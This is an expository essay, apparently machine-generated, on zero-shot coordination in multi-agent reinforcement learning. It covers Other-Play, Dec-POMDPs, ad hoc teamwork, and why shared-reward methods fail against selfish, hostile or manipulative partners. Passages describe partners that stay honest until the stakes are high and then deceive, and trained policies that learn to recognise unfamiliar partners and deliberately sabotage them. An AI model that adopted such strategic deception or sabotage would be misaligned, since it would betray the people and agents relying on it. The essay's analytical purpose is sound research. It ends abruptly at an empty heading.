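# Why Common-Payoff Coordination Methods Break Down Against Adversarial Partners

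## The shared-reward assumption in zero-shot coordination

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of building an agent that plays well with an independently trained partner the first time they meet. The agents are programs trained by reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced the problem in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* with the example of self-driving cars from several firms, which meet daily in unfamiliar traffic situations without the firms having coordinated beforehand. Their formulation assumes that both partners always receive the same reward. Later work has questioned several other parts of the set-up but has mostly kept this assumption.

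### Games, policies and partners

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its action from what it has observed. A best response to a partner's fixed policy is a policy that earns the agent the most reward with that partner. Developers often train agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. To test whether these agents work with other partners, developers use cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Agents that do well in self-play and badly in cross-play have usually learned a convention, an arbitrary shared habit, such as driving on the left, that works only if both partners follow it.

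How much conventions matter depends on the players' interests. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. UBC's *From Optimality to Equilibrium*, a set of lecture slides, gives the condition for pure competition as u₁(a) + u₂(a) = c for every combination of actions a, where u₁ and u₂ are the two players' payoffs and c is a constant; the game is zero-sum when c is zero. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) gives the example of football teammates, who are in a common-payoff game if they care only about winning. If the club pays players a bonus for each goal they score, the game becomes mixed-motive, because each player now also wants to be the one who scores.

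Self-play became known for its success in chess, Go and poker, which are zero-sum in their two-player forms. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) explains why it worked there. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. A two-player zero-sum game can have many equilibria, but they are interchangeable. A player can use its policy from any of them and be guaranteed the same minimum result against every opponent. An agent that finds one equilibrium by playing itself therefore keeps that guarantee against opponents it has never met. Common-payoff games offer no such guarantee, because a policy from one good equilibrium may be worthless with a partner whose policy comes from another.

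Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) make the same contrast with two small decision trees in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the zero-sum tree, the agent plans for the worst case and picks the branch where it expects 3 points, but the human's mistake raises its payoff to 7. In the common-payoff tree, the agent picks the branch where the two of them can earn 8, but the human's mistake leaves both with 1, the lowest payoff available.

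Much of the research uses two common-payoff games, Hanabi and Overcooked. Hanabi is a card game for two to five players, who see everyone's cards except their own and try to build five coloured stacks in order from 1 to 5, for a joint score of at most 25. They can tell one another the colour or rank of cards, but hints are scarce, so good teams rely on conventions that give a hint or a move extra meaning. Overcooked is a video game about cooks who share a kitchen. In the simplified version by Carroll and colleagues, they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it in a dish. Each soup served gives all players a reward of 20.

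### One reward function for everybody

The standard model of such games is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step, each agent receives its own partial view of the world's state and picks an action based on what it has seen and done so far, without access to the others' views. The agents' joint action then produces a reward and moves the world to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the joint action.

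In symbols, following Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, a Dec-POMDP consists of

- a set of agents N = {1, …, N} and a set of states S
- a set of actions Aᵢ for each agent i, which combine into joint actions a = (a₁, …, a_N)
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a)
- a set of observations Oᵢ for each agent, with probabilities O(o | s, a)
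- a reward function R(s, a)
- a distribution b₀ over starting states, and a horizon T

The agents' policies form a joint policy π = (π₁, …, π_N), and its value is the expected total reward J(π) = E[R₀ + R₁ + … + R_T].

In a Dec-POMDP, actions and observations are indexed by agent i, but a single reward function R gives every agent the same number. Describing a selfish partner requires separate functions R₁ and R₂, and therefore a more general model, the partially observable stochastic game, of which the Dec-POMDP is the fully cooperative case. A partner in a Dec-POMDP can be clumsy or follow an unfamiliar convention, but its bad moves reduce its own reward exactly as much as the agent's, so the model cannot represent a partner that benefits from the agent's failure.

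Self-play looks for the joint policy that maximises J(π₁, π₂), but many joint policies may tie for the maximum. Treutlein and colleagues describe two robots on a collision course, which can avoid a crash by both swerving left or both swerving right. Each training run settles on one at random, so robots from different runs crash half the time. Hanabi agents invent stranger conventions. In one pairing that Hu and colleagues examined, the first agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card" and the second read the hint as "play your second card". Overcooked agents trained by self-play did very well with themselves and much worse with a model of human play that Carroll and colleagues had fitted to recorded games. They also did worse with real people, though the drop was smaller.

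### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues introduce their method with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, both get 1 point; otherwise they get nothing. Because the players can't tell the levers apart, neither can do better than choosing at random, and the expected reward is 0.1 points each.

Now one of the ten levers gives a reward of 0.9 instead of 1. A player who still wants the full point must pick among nine identical levers, and two such players match one time in nine, for an expected reward of about 0.11. The 0.9 lever gives less, but it is the only one that both players can single out from the description of the game. Two players who see this get 0.9 every time. Self-play never learns to choose it, because the two copies can settle on the same 1-point lever during training and get a higher reward.

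Other-Play turns this reasoning into a training objective. Call φ a symmetry of the game if it relabels states, actions and observations in a way that leaves the transition probabilities, observations and rewards unchanged; any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is one. Let Φ be the set of all such symmetries. Where self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), Other-Play maximises

E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ], with φ drawn uniformly at random from Φ.

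The agent trains with a partner that plays the same policy under a random relabelling, so a habit that depends on arbitrary labels no longer helps. In the lever game, if each player pulls the 0.9 lever with probability p and otherwise pulls one of the other nine, the objective is 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9. This is 0.11 at p = 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 at p = 1.

Hu and colleagues also argue that Other-Play is the right rule for developers to agree on. They define a meta-equilibrium as a choice of learning rule for each developer such that neither can raise the expected payoff by switching rules alone. According to their proposition, if one developer uses Other-Play, the other also maximises the payoff by using it, and both using it is the best possible meta-equilibrium. They reason that if developers share no labels, any learning rule must produce all relabelled versions of a policy equally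 often. The partners at test time are therefore two uniform mixtures over relabellings, and Other-Play selects the policy whose mixture has the highest expected payoff.

"Best possible" makes sense in this proposition because the shared reward provides a single payoff by which to rank the equilibria. Treutlein and colleagues mention in passing that in games generally, players can prefer different equilibria, so there may be no best one for developers to agree on.

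Hanabi's known symmetries are permutations of its five colours. In each training game, every agent sees the colours shuffled in its own random way. Hu and colleagues added this shuffling to an existing self-play method, the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), and to a variant with an auxiliary task of predicting whether the agent's own cards are playable. They trained twelve agents per method and paired all twelve with one another.

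| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with auxiliary task and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Self-play scores barely drop, and cross-play scores improve a great deal. The auxiliary task alone improved cross-play slightly more than Other-Play alone, and both contributed to the top score. Twenty members of a board-game club then played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second, and Other-Play scored higher in 15 of 20 paired comparisons. Hu and colleagues call this small test preliminary. The club members had not prepared for zero-shot coordination in any technical sense, but like the agents, they were playing for a high joint score.

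### What later work relaxed

The set-up makes at least three assumptions, and a partner could violate any one of them while satisfying the other two. The first is that both partners receive the same reward. The second is that both know exactly which game they are playing, and each knows that the other knows. The third is that the partner was also produced by an attempt at zero-shot coordination. Hu and colleagues state that their agents need to work only with others optimised for the same setting.

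Treutlein and colleagues examined what developers may agree on in advance. They formalised the setting of Hu and colleagues as a "label-free coordination game", whose players are the developers, or principals. Each principal receives the same underlying problem with randomly scrambled labels, trains a joint policy on it with a learning algorithm, and sends one agent to the test. Other-Play is not optimal in this game, as a small example shows. Two agents choose between two levers, twice. A match earns a reward of 1 and a mismatch earns −1, and after the first round each agent sees what the other did. In the first round they can only choose at random, so they match half the time. If they match, they can coordinate in the second round either by both repeating their lever or by both switching. Each plan has an expected total of 0.5 and maximises the Other-Play objective. However, an agent that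 repeats and an agent that switches will always mismatch after a first-round match, so their expected total is −0.5. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that this flaw may account for the gap of about 8 points between self-play and cross-play for plain SAD with Other-Play in Hanabi.

Their fix is a tie-breaking function. Each developer trains several policies with Other-Play, scores them with an agreed function, and keeps the one with the highest score. In the experiments, this function was an arbitrary one, a neural network with random weights from a fixed seed. They proved that Other-Play with tie-breaking is optimal in the label-free problem, and concluded that the problem must be badly posed, since zero-shot coordination was supposed to rule out arbitrary agreements. They would let developers share high-level ideas for an algorithm but not code, parameters or random seeds. Throughout, the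 agents share a reward in the game, and the principals also share a payoff in the game of choosing algorithms.

*Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024) dropped the assumption that everyone knows the game. Its example is a group of rescue robots from different manufacturers after an earthquake, each with its own sensors and its own slightly wrong picture of the task. Each agent sees a distorted copy of the true Dec-POMDP, and the agents have common knowledge of how likely each true game is and how the distortions arise. The noisy version of the lever game has three levers, whose true payoffs are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 2. Each player sees those payoffs with random error added, and the players lose 2 points if they choose different levers.

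Anwar and colleagues showed how to treat this uncertainty as part of an ordinary zero-shot problem. They build a larger Dec-POMDP whose state includes the true game and in which each agent privately observes its own distorted copy, so existing methods such as Other-Play apply unchanged. Self-play agents again did well only with themselves. Agents trained with noise coordinated well when their partner's errors were the same size as their own, but when the sizes differed, they did only as well as if both had the worse information. Training across many noise levels fixed this in a sixteen-round lever game, where a player with poor information could follow one with good information, but it helped little when only one partner had been trained this way.

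Two players in the noisy lever game may look at the same lever and see payoffs of 4 and 7 because they have different information. Their interests are still the same, since the lever has one true payoff that both will receive. A player who learned the true payoff would have no reason to act against the other. Anwar and colleagues mention robustness to adversarial partners as a separate line of research.

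The newest work, *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026), applies the same framework to large language models, testing them on small games with a common reward function. In one, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can signal by switching a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall and let Bob look. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Removing the wall therefore guarantees 5 points, while signalling is a gamble unless the two already agree on what the light means. Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, noted that nothing favoured either code, then chose "light on" for cat as the usual one. GPT-5.2, as Bob, took "light on" to mean dog by "natural convention", so their codes conflicted even though they shared the same reward.

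Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, report much better results from late 2026 models that write a policy as program code, test it in self-play and revise it. Overcooked V2, a harder successor to Overcooked, includes layouts in which partners have to establish a convention during play. On one of these layouts, self-play agents scored 145 with their own partners and −81 in cross-play, while Other-Play agents scored 121 and −3. Policies written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 and 172. Chirra and colleagues also relaxed the ban on prior agreement, because human Hanabi players often settle on conventions before a game. Given a written description of those conventions, Claude Fable 5.1 produced policies that averaged 20.25 points with a bot that follows them; the bot scores 21.05 with itself. Unfamiliar conventions are thus becoming tractable on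 the standard benchmarks. The paper still models the task as a Dec-POMDP with one shared reward function, however, and Chirra and colleagues caution that their scores are not evidence that the agents can coordinate safely with people in the real world.

### Ad hoc teamwork

Ad hoc teamwork, an older line of research, requires less of the partner. An agent must work with unknown teammates of any origin, who need not have prepared for strangers, and it usually learns about them during play. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone et al., 2010) set this as a formal challenge in which an agent has to be ready to cooperate with many types of teammate. The usual approach is to model the teammates. The agent keeps a list of types it might meet, updates its beliefs as it watches, and plays a best response.

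Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination can call for opposite behaviour. In the lever game with nine 1-point levers and one 0.9-point lever, Treutlein and colleagues point out that an ad hoc agent expecting partners from self-play should choose at random among the 1-point levers, because those partners will pull one of them. An agent built for zero-shot coordination should always pull the 0.9-point lever, because the partners it expects will do the same. Either agent would earn nothing with the partners the other expects.

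Ad hoc teamwork allows agents' interests to differ only slightly more than zero-shot coordination does. In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) list a common objective among the field's defining assumptions. Teammates may have individual goals or even different rewards, provided these do not conflict with the common task. The survey treats zero-shot coordination as the special case in which every agent's reward is identical. It counts a football team whose players earn goal bonuses as collaborative because each player "is always acting to achieve the common objective". *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* calls nearly the same team a mixed-motive game. The classifications differ because Mirsky and colleagues assume that no striker would rather earn the bonus than pass to a better-placed teammate.

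*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) goes somewhat further. It describes an Overcooked player who dislikes onions and wants to cook tomato soup. An agent trained with partners who pursued only the official reward ignored the player's tomatoes and spoiled the soup by adding onions. The paper proposes adding partners with varied preferences to training, even preferences that score poorly in the game. This does depart from identical rewards, but the player still wants a soup, and the agent's task is to help make it.

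Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*, found only one earlier work on hostile teammates and attributed this neglect to the assumption of full cooperation. They also noted that evaluation is difficult because an agent might have to treat a saboteur differently from a teammate who is merely incompetent.

### The case for a shared reward

The shared-reward assumption is sensible for the problems zero-shot coordination was built for, such as Hanabi and Overcooked, where the whole team gets one score. It also makes failures easier to interpret. When two agents with the same reward fail together, the cause must be incompatible policies or lack of skill, since neither agent gains by failing. The lever game is informative for this reason. If the agents' interests conflicted, a mismatch could also occur because one of them preferred it.

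Assuming shared rewards was also a correction to an earlier emphasis on zero-sum games. In a rough count, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) found that around 10–15% of citations to multi-agent research from machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers went to work on purely conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics. Agents that play only zero-sum games have no occasion to learn cooperation, so common-payoff games were an obvious place to begin. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) accepts them as a step towards cooperation but calls full cooperation "a particularly easy case" that sidesteps much harder problems.

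Self-driving cars fit the assumption less well than Hanabi does. No driver wants a collision, so a common payoff fairly describes the choice between swerving left and right. But drivers also compete for road space. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* describes a driver who is waiting for a parking space and blocking the cars behind. The driver would gladly let them pass unless one of them is going to take the space.

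## How a hostile partner differs from an unfamiliar one

A car that fails to make way for an ambulance may be following another country's rules, or its software may be poor. It may also be saving its passenger a minute, or its owner may want the ambulance to arrive late. Other drivers see the same failure in each case, but the remedy depends on what the car is trying to achieve. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures of cooperation by the agents' goals, calling them miscoordination when the agents have the same goal and conflict when their goals differ.

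Their example of miscoordination also involves an ambulance. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5, an older language model, on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right, and another on Indian rules, under which cars pull over to the left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Neither fine-tuned model had anything to gain from blocking the ambulance.

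Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. Conflict could get worse, because it comes from the agents' objectives, which more capable agents pursue more effectively. *Institutional AI* (2026) similarly argues that standards and shared conventions can reduce miscoordination, but that conflict follows from what the agents are maximising.

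### Five kinds of partner

Knowing whether a partner shares the agent's goals is not enough to decide how to train the agent. The table below lists five kinds of partner, where R is the agent's own reward.

| Partner | Its reward | Can the agent win it over by adapting? | Would more varied training partners help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has other conventions | R | Yes, by learning the convention | Yes |
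| Incompetent | R, pursued badly | It is already on the agent's side, but the agent has to work around its mistakes | Yes, if they vary in skill |
| Selfish | Its own, regardless of R | Only where cooperation also pays the partner | Only if their rewards vary too |
| Hostile | Rises when R falls | No | Not if they all share R |
| Manipulative | Selfish or hostile | No, and adapting gives it a way to steer the agent | Only if some of them deceive |

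A partner who follows unfamiliar conventions still loses whenever the agent loses, so any adaptation that helps one helps both. Much recent research relies on this shared interest. *CooT* (2025), for example, uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to adapt to a new partner from a record of their earlier games. Its stated target is "pure cooperative coordination under shared rewards".

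Training with varied partners helps an agent handle both unfamiliar conventions and incompetence. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a common method called Fictitious Co-Play. Developers train several pairs of agents from different random starting points and keep copies from the beginning, middle and end of training to use as partners. The different starting points produce different conventions, and the early copies play badly. An early copy may block a doorway in Overcooked by accident, but its training doesn't reward it for doing so. Another method, random reward shaping, adds random bonuses to the training partners' rewards. A bonus for carrying dishes gives a partner a preference for that task, but it doesn't reward the partner for the agent's failure.

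An agent that adapts to a selfish partner can secure cooperation and still end up with a poor payoff. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché et al., 2021) studies bargaining problems, in which several outcomes are efficient but the players disagree about which is best. In one example, the players can settle on payoffs of 15 and 10 or on payoffs of 1 and 11. A selfish second player prefers the latter, so an agent that always gives way to its partner would give up 14 so that the partner could gain 1. This can't happen in a common-payoff game, because both players rank all outcomes identically.

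Stastny and colleagues found that agents cooperated more when they could switch between several standards of fairness. Some failures remained, because an agent flexible enough to cooperate with everyone is also easier to exploit.

A hostile partner gains from the agent's losses, so when the agent adapts to do better, the partner has a reason to change its play. The agent can limit the damage, but no arrangement is better for both. Partners that share the payoff R during training never respond this way, however many conventions they cover.

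A manipulative partner may be selfish or hostile, but it differs from other partners in that it gets what it wants by changing what the agent believes or learns. An ad hoc agent that matches its teammates to a list of known types is easy to manipulate, because the partner can act like a helpful type until the agent classifies it as one.

### Hard cases

A partner that cares only about its own reward is as good as a teammate if that reward equals R in every outcome, because the two are then playing a common-payoff game.

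Nearly equal rewards protect the agent almost as well as equal ones. If the two rewards never differ by more than a small amount ε, and the partner changes its play without reducing its own reward, the agent's reward can fall by at most 2ε, because the rewards can differ by up to ε both before and after the change. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result about incentives. Suppose all members of a team use the same strategy, and no small change made by all of them together improves it. If their payoffs are equal to within ε, no member can gain more than kε by deviating alone, where k is a constant that depends on the game.

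Both results require the rewards to be close in every outcome the partner can bring about, including those that never came up in testing. For example, two self-driving taxis from rival firms have similar rewards for avoiding a collision, but their rewards conflict when both could pick up the passenger at the next corner.

Selfishness and hostility can be impossible to tell apart. Hammond and colleagues point out that two agents who both want a prize that only one can win have symmetric goals but not identical ones. In that contest, a selfish rival acts exactly as a hostile one would, because it can gain only by making the agent lose. Their behavior can differ only when the game also has outcomes that are good or bad for both players. A hostile partner may then give up some of its own reward to make the agent worse off, which a selfish partner won't do.

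It is harder to distinguish hostility from incompetence. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into a policy. Write p(R) for the policy that planner p produces from reward R. Now define an opposite planner, −p, which does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Then

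(−p)(−R) = p(R).

A skilled partner that wants the agent to fail behaves exactly like one that wants it to succeed but mistakes the most harmful actions for the most helpful. Because their policies are identical, an observer can't tell them apart by watching longer. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help either, Armstrong and Mindermann argue, because the two are about equally complex. The observer has to add an assumption about the kinds of mistakes partners tend to make.

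Honest mistakes can depend on the agent's choices, just as sabotage does. Suppose the agent announces its lever before each of 50 rounds of the ten-lever game, and the partner pulls a different lever every time. A partner pulling levers at random would do this with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so random error is unlikely. But a well-meaning partner that takes "three" to mean "leave lever three to me" would also miss every time. If it can learn, it has a reason to drop this reading once it sees the scores, while a hostile partner has no reason to change. If it can't learn, the agent again faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

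An agent needs to know whether its partner is confused or hostile, because patience and clear signals help a confused partner, while a hostile one can use them against the agent. For this reason, Fujimoto and colleagues argue that testing ad hoc teams against adversaries requires more than adding a few bad partners. Researchers would have to specify how often adversaries join the team, how varied they are, and how the reward function accounts for their number and type.

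### The Other-Play argument, step by step

Hu and colleagues argue in five steps that if one developer uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too.

1. The developers share no labels, so any learning rule produces all relabelled versions of a policy equally often.
2. Relabelling both players' policies in the same way leaves the expected reward unchanged. A policy's Other-Play score is therefore its expected reward when the two players' parts of it are relabelled independently.
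3. Other-Play selects the policy with the highest score.
4. The partner receives the same reward as the agent. If the partner's developer could gain by switching to another learning rule, the switch would also produce a pair of policies with a higher score, but the score is already at its maximum.
5. The partner's developer therefore can't gain by switching.

The ties that Treutlein and colleagues found are a gap in step 3, and they can occur even when everyone wants the same thing. Step 4 fails when the partner maximises something other than the agent's reward. The first three steps can still hold, because they are about labels and the agent's reward. But a maximum of the agent's reward need not be a maximum of the partner's, so the partner may gain by switching, and the agent may lose as a result.

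Step 4 is a case of a general fact about common-payoff games, which Emmons and colleagues trace to 1970s work in economics. The joint strategy with the highest common payoff is always an equilibrium, because a deviation that helped one player would help everyone, so the original payoff would not have been the highest. If the partner's reward is −R, a deviation that helps the partner hurts the agent. The partner's best reply to an Other-Play agent is therefore whatever policy gives that agent the least.

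Hiding the labels does not protect against a hostile partner. In the lever game with nine 1-point levers and one 0.9-point lever, a hostile developer can identify the 0.9 lever from the description as easily as a friendly developer can. Strangers can coordinate by predicting that their partner will choose that lever, but an opponent can make the same prediction and choose a different one.

### The minimax floor

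An agent's maximin value is the most it can guarantee itself, whatever the other players do. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy achieves this value, and this guarantee underlies the success of self-play in chess.

The guarantee follows from the definition of equilibrium. Let J(π₁, π₂) be the agent's expected reward when it plays π₁ and the other player plays π₂, and let π₁* and π₂* be an equilibrium. Each is a best response to the other. In a zero-sum game, the opponent's best response is the one that makes J as small as possible. Any other strategy must leave the agent at least as well off:

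J(π₁*, π₂) ≥ J(π₁*, π₂*) for every π₂.

In a common-payoff game, the partner's best response makes J as large as possible, so the inequality turns round:

J(π₁*, π₂) ≤ J(π₁*, π₂*) for every π₂.

A chess program that has learned an equilibrium strategy gets at least the equilibrium reward, and may get more if its opponent departs from equilibrium. But a Hanabi agent that has learned an equilibrium strategy can't get more than the equilibrium reward if its partner departs from equilibrium, and may lose everything.

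An equilibrium of a common-payoff game may happen to guarantee its payoff against a hostile partner, but it doesn't have to. Emmons and colleagues describe two identical taxis, Auto and Mobile, and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same group. In the best equilibrium, each taxi serves a different group. But if Auto always drives to work, a hostile Mobile can do the same and cut the payoff to 1.

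In another equilibrium, each taxi tosses a coin. Auto then averages only 1.5 with a cooperative partner, but it averages 1.5 whatever Mobile does, which is the most Auto can guarantee itself. Self-play does not favor the coin toss, because it maximizes the payoff with a cooperative partner.

### The lever game with hostile partners

The lever game shows how much such a guarantee is worth. Suppose the partner gains whatever the agent loses and knows the agent's policy. An Other-Play agent always pulls the 0.9 lever, so the partner pulls a different one and the agent gets 0.

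The agent can protect itself by choosing at random. If it pulls lever k with probability pₖ, and a match on that lever pays rₖ, then a partner that pulls lever k gives it an expected reward of pₖrₖ. A hostile partner will choose the lever for which this product is smallest. The agent therefore does best to make all ten products equal to some value v, which means setting pₖ = v/rₖ. Since the probabilities must add up to 1,

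9v + v/0.9 = 1, so v = 1/(9 + 1/0.9) ≈ 0.099.

The agent pulls the 0.9 lever about 11.0% of the time and each of the others about 9.9% of the time, so it averages 0.099 points against any partner.

That includes friendly partners, with whom Other-Play would have earned 0.9. Let h be the share of partners that are hostile, and let the rest use Other-Play. An Other-Play agent expects 0.9(1 − h), and an agent using the safe mixture expects 0.099 regardless. Other-Play is the better bet as long as

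0.9(1 − h) > 0.099,

which holds until about 89% of partners are hostile. Blending the two policies doesn't help on either side of this limit, because the expected reward changes in a straight line from one to the other.

This looks like a strong case for ignoring hostile partners, but it depends on a miss costing nothing. Now let an unmatched pull cost the agent 5 points, and let the agent walk away for 0. Random pulling is no longer safe, since even the best mixture loses about 4.4 points on average against a hostile partner. The most the agent can guarantee itself is 0, by walking away. Pulling the 0.9 lever is worthwhile only if

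0.9(1 − h) − 5h > 0, or h < 0.9/5.9 ≈ 15%.

If the penalty for a miss were 50 points, the limit would be below 2%. More generally, let g be the reward for trusting a friendly partner, c the loss from trusting a hostile one, s the reward from the safe option, and h the probability that the partner is hostile. Trusting has a higher expected reward than the safe option when h is below (g − s)/(g + c).

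The partners' hostility and the agent's policy are the same in all these versions, but the policy does more damage when the penalty for misplaced trust is larger. A benchmark in which failure means only a missed reward will therefore make an agent designed for shared rewards look safer than it would be where failure brings a large loss.

### Messages from a partner with other interests

In a common-payoff game, an agent can trust that its partner's messages are honest, because the partner has no motive to lie. Hammond and colleagues note that one agent can announce what it will do and the others can follow. The partner may still be mistaken, or the two may attach different meanings to a signal.

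Economists study this kind of communication as "cheap talk", meaning messages that affect payoffs only through what the receiver does next. Wolitzky (2024) describes the two extremes in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*. If sender and receiver have the same interests, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything it knows. In a zero-sum game, no equilibrium gives either player more than it would get if the messages were meaningless. A message that helped the receiver would hurt the sender, so the sender would send a different one.

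Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed communication between players whose interests only partly align. In their model, the sender knows a number that the receiver doesn't, and the receiver chooses an action that affects both players. In equilibrium, the sender never reports the exact number, but in effect reports only which of several intervals it lies in. They also show that, under further assumptions, the sender's messages can be more informative when the two players' preferences are more similar.

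Wolitzky's slides include a version that is easy to calculate. The number θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants its action to equal θ, the sender wants it to equal θ + b, and each player's loss is the square of the distance from its preferred action. The bias b measures how far their interests diverge. If the receiver believed exact reports, the sender would add b to each one, so the receiver can't trust them.

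Vague reports can be credible. With b = 0.1, the sender can report whether θ is above or below 0.3. The receiver responds to "below" with an action of 0.15 and to "above" with 0.65, the midpoints of the two intervals. A sender whose θ is exactly 0.3 wants an action of 0.4, which is equally far from both. Senders with a lower θ prefer 0.15 and those with a higher θ prefer 0.65, so none of them gains by lying.

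In this version, an equilibrium with N intervals exists only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. The sender can distinguish at most seven intervals when b is 0.01, three when it is 0.05 and two when it is 0.1. Once b reaches 0.25, the sender's messages carry no information.

Small differences of interest do less harm when there are only a few possibilities to report. Wolitzky gives an example in which θ must be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. A sender with a bias of 3/16 would exaggerate by one step. With a bias below 1/8, exaggerating by one step would overshoot what the sender wants by more than honesty falls short of it, so complete honesty is an equilibrium. A slightly selfish partner may therefore be reliable on questions with only a few possible answers but unreliable on questions of degree.

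These models cover a single exchange between players who know each other's interests. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models repeated exchanges in which the receiver is unsure of the sender's motives. A dishonest sender then has a reason to tell the truth for a while, because consistently providing accurate and valuable information makes the sender credible. At some point, the sender may benefit from using that credibility to deceive the receiver.

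Suppose a partner sends the agent one message per round. The agent gains the round's stake if it follows a true message and loses the stake if it follows a false one. For ten rounds the stake is 1 and the partner is honest, so the agent gains 10 points. In the eleventh round the stake is 20 and the partner lies. The agent ends 10 points down, although ten of the eleven messages were true. A hostile partner that gains what the agent loses has given up 10 points over the first ten rounds to win 20 in the eleventh.

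Counting true messages is misleading here because the partner chose when to lie. Only 10 of the 30 points at stake depended on true messages. An agent could avoid an overall loss by never risking more than it has already gained from a partner. Under this rule, it would have staked at most 10 points in the last round, but it would also have missed half the gain if the partner had been honest.

The agent's mistake may be what it concluded from the first ten rounds. Ten true messages are good evidence against a partner that lies half the time, since such a partner would produce them only about once in a thousand tries, but they are no evidence against one that behaves exactly like an honest partner until the stake is high. If one partner in ten lies this way and the rest are honest, the chance of a false message in the eleventh round is still one in ten. Following the message is still worthwhile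 at these stakes, with an expected gain of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 16 points. If a false message made the agent lose 200 points, the agent should expect to lose 2 points by following the message.

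## Adversarial diversity and the problem of sabotage

To build an agent that can cope with unfamiliar partners, a developer needs varied partners for training and testing. If all the test partners play alike, a high score may mean only that the agent shares their habits. Writing varied partners by hand takes expert knowledge, and rerunning one algorithm from different random starting points doesn't let the developer control how much the resulting policies differ. Adversarial diversity methods make difference part of the training objective by rewarding each new policy for scoring well with copies of itself and badly with the other policies in the set. These methods reliably produce policies that fail with one another, but often because a policy has learned to recognise unfamiliar partners and deliberately play badly with them.

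### Measuring difference by incompatibility

Some earlier methods rewarded policies for choosing different actions. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) points out that a humanoid robot could easily satisfy such a measure by wiggling a finger at a different moment in each run, without ever learning a second way to walk. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) gives an example from Overcooked in which two pairs of cooks divide the work in the same way but walk different routes to the pot. The pairs could swap members and still make as much soup, so a new partner does not need to learn both routes.

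Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, turned the swap into a training objective. Their method, LIPO, trains a population of policies together, and each policy π_A maximises

J(π_A, π_A) − λ · max J(π_A, π_B),

where the maximum is over the other policies π_B in the population. The first term is the self-play score. The second is the cross-play score with whichever other policy gets on best with π_A, and λ sets how much it counts. Charakorn and colleagues prove that incompatible policies can't be similar. Compatible policies can still differ, as the two pairs of cooks do, so LIPO has an additional term that encourages variation within each policy. In a version of Overcooked with several recipes, one run produced eight policies with six different preferences among them, such as chopped onion or tomato and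 carrot salad.

Sarkar and colleagues built a small game, Blind Bandits, in which this kind of objective works as intended. Two players each make a series of left-or-right choices without seeing the other's. Many combinations of choices earn a reward S, one earns a different reward G, and the rest earn nothing. Policies that earn S all work with one another, but not with the policy that earns G. A method that rewards different actions tends to find several policies that all earn S. If the first policy earns S and the objective subtracts the full cross-play score, a second policy that also earns S scores S − S = 0, while one that earns G scores G − 0 = G. In the experiments, the second policy consistently learned to earn G.

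*Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) groups LIPO with similar methods under the name adversarial diversity and criticises them as heuristic. It argues that nobody has shown why lower cross-play scores should make the final agent more robust in general, and that these methods can miss some of the partners an agent should train with.

### Handshakes

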